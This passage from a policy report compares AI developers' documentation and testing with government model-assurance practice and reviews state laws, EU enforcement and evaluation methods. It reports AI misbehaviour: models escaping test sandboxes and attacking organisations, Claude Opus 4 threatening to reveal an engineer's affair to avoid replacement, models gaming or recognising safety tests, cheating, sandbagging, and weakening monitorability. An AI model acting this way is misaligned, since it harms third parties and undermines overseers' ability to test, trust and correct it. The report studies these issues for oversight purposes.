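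|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework and a transparency report for each new model | Much the same |
| Sent to the state | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models; critical safety incidents | Disclosure filings; safety incidents |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Similar |
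| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In the framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the developer must also explain how it protects unreleased models from theft and governs its own use of them. Each transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer has to include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, while large developers also summarize their risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators.

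A system card with the necessary contents can serve as the report under the California law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the same is true under the New York law, so developers don't have to write nearly the same document twice. But neither law sets a standard for how specific the intended uses must be, so "general assistance with writing, coding and research" might be enough.

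California sensibly requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The developer must also keep the full version for five years. For example, a developer that tests its model on 40 virology problems might publish that the model solved 31, tell readers that it withheld the problems because they could help someone make a weapon, and keep them on file. UK departments have no such duty when they leave a model off their published lists.

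Reports to the state are harder for outsiders to obtain. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives both, will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents each year from 2027. SB 53 also summarises an older California law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

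New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make rules and enforce the RAISE Act. It already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff know how to examine a company's records, but it is unclear whether they can judge a virology test. Companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state have to prepare for the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

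### Whether federal law will override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't override a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress has considered several bills without passing one.

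A June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act could override three state laws on frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill with sponsors from both parties, went to House committees on 23 July and was still pending there, according to LegiScan (2026). One sponsor, Scott Peters, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office and contrasted them with rules that vary among fifty states. The bill would require transparency and independent assessments from companies that spend heavily on AI research.

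Senate negotiators went further in September, with a draft that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Pre-emption could therefore leave developers with stricter or weaker duties, depending on what replaced the state laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences among states to continue, though a federal standard is possible. For now, developers have to comply with California's law and prepare for New York's.

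A White House framework gives the government access to the most powerful AI models before their public release. This is regulator-only disclosure, and officials have not published the framework itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers complain the process shuts them out. An ethics watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

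### How the EU enforces its rules

The Commission could not penalise developers of general-purpose models during the first year of the new duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* noted that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

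According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and plans to use its enforcement powers when these dialogues are not enough. It had been holding them for a year before it could fine anyone. The dialogues resemble bank supervision, in which an examiner often raises a problem privately before taking formal action. They leave outsiders with little evidence of whether a company has improved its documents.

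The first serious test of these powers concerns two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies.

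Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and was assessing their replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

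The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed in October about whether this exemption covers the incidents. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but apparently neither company meant its model to leave the test environment. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

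The answer matters for documentation because a model can cause harm before the developer has to finish its Model Report. California and New York deal with this more directly by requiring large developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks. But a break-in that hurt nobody might not count as a critical safety incident in California, because the state's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe.

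Officials also need enough staff to read the documents they receive. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. California's Attorney General can seek penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), but readers of a published report may be the first to notice a problem with it.

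### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, measures how much companies make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model (such as data, labour and energy), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

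The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Six declined, so the researchers gathered public information on them with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then respond to their draft scores.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
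| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The average score fell from 58 to 41, but this exaggerates how much companies changed. The four newcomers averaged only about 22, and several high scorers from 2024 were no longer in the Index. The nine companies with scores in both years fell from about 55 to 49 on average. The researchers also made some indicators harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. Stanford CRFM's page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent, and that companies that write their own reports tend to score better.

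Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but it didn't for its 2025 model. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The AI Office can now ask for much of this information, so the EU rules may have given a few officials access to what nobody outside the companies had before, without making any of it public.

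A high score is also weak evidence of safety. Only ten indicators concern risks or safeguards, five for each, so a company could fail all ten and still score 90. Most companies published evaluations of their models, but outsiders often could not repeat them, and no company adequately disclosed whether it had trained its model on the test questions. A customer choosing a model for medical files would probably do better to look at individual indicators than at the total.

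The scores are a year old and predate both California's law and the EU's power to impose fines, so they can't show whether either has made companies more open. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, was also vice-chair of the EU's transparency chapter, which may help explain why the Index and the form cover similar information.

### A system card compared with the AQuA Book's list

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, predates all these duties. It is still a useful comparison with the documents the AQuA Book expects, because it is about 120 pages long and covers an unusually wide range of subjects.

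| Government document | Nearest counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Rules for the model's behaviour, published separately | A particular decision and a commissioner who agreed to it |
| Design document | Brief account of the training process | The model's size and architecture |
| Assumptions log | Assumptions within the risk assessments | A list showing who made each one and how reliable it is |
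| Data log | General description of the sources | Most of the sources by name |
| Decisions log | Reasons for the level of safeguards | Most decisions about design |
| Record of checks | Detailed test results | A full record of who reviewed each test |
| User and technical documentation | Guides for customers, published separately | Conditions for most particular uses |
| Assurance statement | Summary of the release decision | A judgment by a separate assurer that the model suits a given use |
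| Sunset date | Notices that a model will be withdrawn | A date after which users should stop trusting its results |

The data log shows how large some of these gaps are. Anthropic said the training data ran to March 2025 and came from the public internet, outside suppliers, contractors, users who had agreed to share their conversations, and text generated within the company. An analyst who gave "births data and surveys" as the sources for a school forecast would have to provide more detail, because a reviewer could not find or check the data.

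The card is much stronger on test results. Anthropic reported how often the models refused harmful requests, how they responded to hidden instructions on web pages, and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. The National Audit Office found no public information on most of the government models it looked up. The card also explains, as a decisions log should, that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons.

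The missing specification is harder to fix. Anthropic could publish the model's size, but it could not name the decision the model was built to inform, because there wasn't one. The same problem affects the assurance statement. The council could have covered its forecast in two sentences, but a developer would need similar statements for medical summaries, legal advice, school forecasts and thousands of other uses. It could write them for the most common or dangerous uses and leave customers to write the rest.

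Some of what developers publish has no counterpart on the government list. Safety frameworks set thresholds of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards, but a department has no reason to test a forecast of oil revenue for such abilities. Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 would act against the wishes of the people using it. In one fictional scenario, the model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of trials. The card also includes an assessment of the model's possible welfare, including its apparent preferences and signs of distress.

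Wan and colleagues look for records of things the AQuA Book doesn't list, such as a reward scheme for people who find faults, protection for whistleblowers and a process for reporting misuse. Government bodies may have general policies on some of these, but they don't usually attach them to a particular model. Departments that buy general-purpose AI may need to start doing so.

### Why developers withhold information

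Developers give three main reasons for withholding details. Publishing a training method could help competitors copy it, publishing test questions about weapons could help criminals, and describing security measures could help thieves steal the model. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

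Ben Schmidt, then at the AI company Nomic, replied that people need to know about the training data to decide where a model should not be used. A hospital, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical notes in its patients' languages. It could learn a lot by testing the model on its own notes, but knowing about the training data would help it choose what to test.

IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose much more than most of its competitors do and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may insist on such information, and its models are not at the frontier. OpenAI or Google might lose more by revealing how they train theirs. IBM's example therefore weakens any claim that these disclosures are impractical, but it doesn't settle whether they would harm a frontier developer.

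The reasons for withholding information also apply much more strongly to some items than to others. A working recipe for a virus is dangerous to publish, and a description of the locks on a data centre may be too. It is harder to see how a criminal could use the amount of energy consumed in training, or the number of test questions that appeared in the training data. A rival might learn something about costs from the energy figure, but the number of test questions would mainly help customers judge whether the test scores can be trusted.

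Developers may also be secretive because they fear lawsuits, though they have less incentive to say so. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books, and a detailed list of training sources could help others decide whether to sue. Developers might reasonably want to avoid giving their opponents evidence, but people whose work a company has copied have an equally good reason to want the list. This is partly why the EU made the training summary public instead of leaving it with the AI Office.

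## Testing general-purpose models with and without a defined use

Even if a developer published everything it knew about a model, a customer would still need to check whether the model suited a particular job. When the job is clear, this is ordinary validation. The UK government has done it for a tool that uses language models to sort responses to public consultations.

### Sorting consultation responses

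The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read some of the responses, list the common themes, and then note which themes each response mentions. The Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools, created Consult to do most of this work. Consult suggests the themes, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns themes to each response. Consult also rewords any suggested theme that takes a side, according to *Consult*, the tool's public transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

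In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions was consulting on changes to health and disability benefits, and had to decide whether to use Consult on the full set of responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to the consultation's 17 questions. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed each response, which showed how often reviewers disagreed. In the second phase, only one person reviewed each. All the reviewers could see the themes Consult assigned, and they changed any they thought were wrong.

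The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses a theme or assigns a wrong one. Suppose a respondent complains about travel costs, waiting times and the length of a form, but Consult assigns only the first two themes. Both are right, so its precision is 100 per cent. It found two themes out of three, so its recall is 67 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.8. The Incubator calculated a score for each response and averaged the scores.

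| Validation step | What the Incubator did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how far people agree | Two people reviewed each of 17,000 responses | F1 of 0.710; identical themes for 65% |
| Compare the model with people | One person reviewed each of 70,738 responses | F1 of 0.816; no changes to 73% |
| Check for missing themes | Reviewers could choose "none of the above" | Chosen for 4.5% of responses |
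| Estimate the effect on the findings | Ranked 140 common themes with and without the reviewers' changes | Average move of half a place; largest move three places |
| Compare groups of people | Split the scores by whether respondents reported a disability | F1 of 0.819 with a disability, 0.815 without |
| Check for data drift | Reviewed 3,400 more responses after the consultation closed | F1 of 0.849 |

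A department could use the same steps to test a statistical model or a new team of clerks. Nobody had to understand how the language model worked internally, because the reviewers could read each response and judge the themes for themselves. The department also knew which responses it wanted to analyse and what it would do with the results. It mainly needed to know which concerns were most common, so the Incubator could reasonably treat a small change in the count for one theme as less serious than a change in the order of the themes.

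### How much the scores prove

The Incubator concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were editing Consult's output, which made that result likely even if the output was incomplete. Suppose Consult assigns "travel costs" and "waiting times" to a response, then one reviewer adds "length of form" and another adds "rude staff". Each reviewer's list has an F1 score of 0.8 against Consult's, but only 0.67 against the other reviewer's.

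The design did not guarantee a good result, though. The Incubator also tested Consult on responses submitted through a campaign website. In the first phase, the two reviewers' F1 score against each other was about 0.48, and Consult scored about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other. In the second phase, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator does not explain the increase, but experts gave feedback on the themes between the two phases of the main evaluation, and better themes may have made the campaign responses easier to sort too. If so, the main comparison is also slightly unfair, because agreement between people was measured in the first phase and Consult's performance in the second. In a better test, some reviewers would start from a blank list, using the same themes and responses.

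Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed only 6,498. The Incubator takes this to mean that reviewers were more inclined than Consult to include a theme. It could also mean that Consult often misses themes, in which case reviewers who worked quickly from its draft probably missed some too. Reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each response, though many responses were very short.

Evaluations of Consult on other subjects were also encouraging. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports an F1 score of 0.76 for a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with no changes to 60 per cent of the responses. According to Think Digital Partners (2025), Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours was the total, the experts had less than two seconds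 per response and can have read only a sample.

The check on disability status doesn't cover other ways a tool might treat people unequally. The Department for Transport has developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science. Computer Weekly reported a warning in the tool's evaluation that a language model may do worse on responses in poor English or slang. A department could test for this by adding another row to the table.

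The scores also apply only to the use the Incubator tested. It excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses from the rankings, because they would hardly affect the overall picture. But one lawyer among thousands of respondents might notice that the proposed rules contradict an existing law. An official looking for objections like that would need a different test, even with the same tool and responses.

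### No list of uses to sample from

The language models behind such tools can also write poems, plan holidays and correct computer code. A company that releases one for general use has nothing like the department's pile of responses, or even a multi-use model's known groups of users. The company can study past conversations, but people will find new uses for the next model, partly because it can do things the last one could not.

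Developers and researchers therefore rely on benchmarks, and often combine several into an index. Such an index can hide differences that matter to a customer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on its general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 points. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A software company that chose by the general index would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

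Epoch has also tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65 per cent on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable.

An earlier article by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggests several reasons for such gaps. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In real work, a model may also have to find the relevant background and choose its own tools.

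Epoch could run this test because it knew what work it wanted done. Its results are useful to Epoch and perhaps to similar research groups, but a hospital would learn little from them about medical summaries. The hospital would have to run a similar test on its own files.

### No agreed answer to compare with

Consult's reviewers chose from a fixed list of themes, and pairs of reviewers still disagreed on 35 per cent of the responses. The Incubator acknowledged that a reviewer's choice was not necessarily correct, so it used agreement between people as its standard. This is sensible when people are doing the same narrow task.

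Agreement works less well as a measure of quality for a policy briefing. Two officials writing briefings on school places may choose different facts, order them differently and recommend different sites. Low agreement between them would not show that either briefing was bad, and a model's briefing could resemble both while repeating a mistake they share.

Epoch's staff dealt with this by grading the work by hand. They noticed that models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An automatic marking scheme would probably have missed much of this. But the grades reflect what Epoch wants from its staff, and another employer might care more about speed or cost.

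A developer could instead ask users which answers they prefer. That gives a score for almost any task, but it can reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI found when users liked an update that flattered them.

### Answers and models that vary

Because a language model's answers vary, one correct answer doesn't show that the next will be correct. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

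The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. These models succeeded at least once on every family, so their problem was reliability rather than ability. For the weakest of the 18, the gap between what it could get right at least once and what it got right consistently was about 80 percentage points.

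Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly and the chances are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The drop still matters because many jobs depend on getting several answers right together. For example, a benefits official who relies on a model to find four facts in a claimant's file needs all four to be correct.

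These figures do not show how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam contains a disproportionate number of questions that are hard for AI. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the average is less of a concern for a department that only sorts text than for one that reads photographs of damaged roads.

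A supplier may also replace the model with a new version that scores better on average but worse on one customer's task. If the language model behind Consult changed, the Incubator could repeat its final check of 3,400 responses and compare the scores. A developer with thousands of customers can't repeat all their checks before an update, and many customers won't have any. The developer could at least keep the old version available while customers test the new one.

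### Workings that reviewers cannot judge

A reviewer could judge whether the council's forecast is conceptually sound by asking why the analyst assumed that enrolment would continue as before. A language model has no list of assumptions to question in this way. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its developer adjusted automatically during training, and nobody can read a theory of medicine or law from them.

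The closest substitute is often the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A reviewer can read it to see, for example, whether the model dismissed a page of a medical file or never mentioned it. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests frontier models, warns that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

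Researchers can also use interpretability tools to try to link patterns in a model's internal activity to recognisable ideas. Anthropic uses such tools in its safety audits. They can show that a particular idea was active when the model made a choice, which is useful evidence about that choice, but a reviewer learns much more about a spreadsheet by reading every formula in it.

Consult shows that a department may not need to understand how a model produced its output if people can check that output directly and an error does limited harm. Understanding matters more when a test can't include the situations people worry about most, because they then need some reason to think the model will behave in those situations as it did in the test.

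### Models that recognise tests

A model that forecasts school places gives the same result whether an assurer or a head teacher runs it, but a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an oddly convenient set of files or a fictional company name. In the Institute's testing, a pre-release version of one recent model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never showing such awareness to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

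In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of the obvious worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference to its scores. Correctly describing what the test measured raised scores substantially, while a wrong description lowered them. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that mistook a test of caution for a test of skill might ignore a warning to finish the task.

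A smaller experiment shows that the more familiar worry can also be justified. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could complete by cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

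The two results may be compatible, because the added line mentioned a test and also hinted that it was about behaviour, which is close to the correct description that improved scores at OpenAI. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports this comparison for only one task, so it is weak evidence about how Fable behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic has measured how often its models' behaviour in audits seems to depend on awareness of being tested. Its tools linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is strong, because a reader can't tell from the 43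 per cent figure whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it looked.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an evaluation at the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were not real (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nobody can get hurt.

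### What 3,000 successful tests can show

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5 per cent if the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and smaller if the rate is higher. The developer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

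If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, possibly zero, but the tests cannot rule out 1,000. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

The limit of 1,000 failures a day holds only if the tests resemble the actual uses. Suppose a tenth of the million daily uses involve long scanned documents, which the tests left out, and the model fails on 5 per cent of them. That would produce 5,000 failures a day, and further tests on short, clean documents would not reveal the problem.

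The tests also have to be independent. A developer might write 100 questions and put each one in 30 slightly different ways. If the model tends to get all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the 3,000 tests provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures a day. The markers also have to recognise failures. If they miss half of them, the limit doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

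The calculation is much more reliable for a tool like Consult. The department could choose responses at random from the set it planned to analyse, and the final check covered the risk that late responses would differ from early ones. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such set to sample from, so its limit of 0.1 per cent applies to the tests and may not apply beyond them.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

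Developers and governments have found several ways around these problems. One is to test whether a model can do specific dangerous things instead of whether it is good in general. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists some of what the AI Security Institute examines, including models' cyber security abilities, their help with biology and chemistry, and their capacity to act autonomously.

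Developers use such tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold at which they have committed, in their safety frameworks, to add safeguards. For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Testers could ask two groups of novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure, one with the model and one without it. If the group with the model did much better, the company might treat the threshold as reached and add filters and stronger protection against theft of the model.

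Testing for misuse restores a defined task and a standard for judging it. The lack of a list of uses also matters less, because testers want to know what a determined criminal could get from the model rather than what an average user will ask for. A single convincing success shows that the model has the ability, even if it took 3,000 attempts.

Failure is harder to interpret than success because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time, and a criminal with more patience might succeed. A model might also do badly on purpose to hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that models have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe" among the limits of its analysis.

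Companies can also change the thresholds. In the same report, Anthropic updated two of them, for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for a change, since early thresholds were often vague, but someone comparing two reports has to check whether the model or the threshold has changed. These tests also don't measure ordinary mistakes, so a model far below every threshold could still leave an occupational therapist's note out of a summary.

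### Restricting uses

A company can also limit what people do with a model. For example, officials can use Consult to sort responses but can't ask it for legal advice. This restriction turns a general-purpose model into a tool with one use, so testers again have a known set of cases and a chance of agreeing on good answers. A customer can often restrict a model without the developer's help, by controlling which documents go into it and what happens to its output.

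Restrictions on a general chatbot are much weaker. A developer can forbid certain uses in its terms, train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but a filter that blocks questions about explosives leaves every other subject open. People also find ways around the safeguards. In the Institute's tests, the time experts needed to find a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But the UK government acknowledged that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

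Someone who assesses a restricted model has to test the restriction as well, and decide which people it needs to stop. A restriction that takes a few hours to bypass may deter a curious teenager, but it won't stop a well-funded criminal group. This is fairly easy for a tool inside a government department, where every user is a known employee, but much harder when anyone with an email address can open an account.

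### Arguing a safety case

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The engineers start with that conclusion, break it down into smaller claims and give evidence for each one. A reviewer can then object to one step without disputing the whole document.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what such an argument would need to show about models that might try to undermine their developers. Apollo tests models for this kind of behaviour. It thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

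1. Training did not give the model an incentive to undermine its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would notice if the model's reasoning turned in that direction.

The fourth claim depends on being able to follow a model's reasoning, which the AI Security Institute thinks is becoming harder. A safety case shows that dependence, so if a new model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, the developer knows which claim needs other support.

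Part of Anthropic's report is organised as eight numbered claims about the risk that a model acts against people's wishes in important settings. The third is that there is "very unlikely" to be a severe and general problem of this kind that the company doesn't know about. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and an assessment of their behaviour. None of the four goes further than "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

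How much is gained by combining pieces of evidence depends on how independent they are. Suppose two checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only one time in 100. But if both fail whenever the model recognises a test, both will miss it about one time in ten, and the second check adds almost nothing. In the report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both the assessment of the current models and the experience with earlier ones could be weaker evidence.

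A safety case restores something like an intended use, because it has to name the setting and the harm it addresses. It can also cover the controls around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Testing the model alone can't show whether those procedures are adequate. But a safety case doesn't produce new evidence about how the model behaves, and a neat argument based on weak evidence may persuade people more than it should.

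### Monitoring after release

Once people are using a model, the developer can monitor what they ask instead of guessing, including uses that nobody predicted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and use as one of the company's three main approaches, along with fixed tests and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

Monitoring after release can also cover far more cases than tests before release. Suppose a model fails once in every 5,000 uses. A developer that runs 3,000 realistic tests has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If people then use the model a million times a day, it will fail about 200 times a day. A monitor that checks 10,000 of those uses at random and detects half the failures among them should find about one a day, so the developer would know about the problem within a week or two.

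By then the model would have failed well over a thousand times. That may be acceptable for clumsy translations, but not for a failure that could kill people. So developers also use monitors that can stop an agent before it acts, and often have a second AI model read the agent's actions and reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many of these techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

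Monitoring also can't supply a correct answer where there wasn't one before. A bank that does outcomes analysis can wait a year and count the borrowers who defaulted. A chatbot developer can see that someone asked whether to stop taking a medicine, but will rarely learn what the person did or whether it harmed them. Monitoring only the summaries of medical files doesn't reveal what they left out, so a department would still have to compare a random sample of them with the full files.

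Records of real use can also show whether the earlier tests were accurate. Hsu and Arnesen needed comparable decisions from real use to discover that OpenAI's safety tests made models look worse than they were. OpenAI is starting to track the difference between test results and real use, which could help it find tests that exaggerate or miss a danger.

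## Who checks the developer's work

A developer usually chooses its own safety tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. Three kinds of reviewer may check that work: teams inside the company, outside evaluators it invites, and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Bank supervisors would ask whether these reviewers have the expertise to find a fault, the independence to judge it objectively and the standing to get it fixed. On the evidence so far, none of them clearly has all three qualities.

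| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Strong, with the fullest access | Weak | Depends on the company's managers |
| Invited evaluator | Strong on some risks | Partial | Can persuade the company and inform the public |
| Government institute | Strong in the UK; fewer staff in the US | Has public funding but needs the company's cooperation | Weak by itself, though governments have other powers |

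### Teams inside the company

A developer's employees know its model best and can usually see the most evidence about it. Anthropic has published some of its internal criticism. It released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examines whether its models might take harmful actions that contribute to a catastrophe, along with an internal and an external review.

Internal reviewers can get a fault fixed only if managers listen. OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter people even though its expert testers felt uneasy about it. Those testers could not provide effective challenge by the banks' standard, even if their instincts were good.

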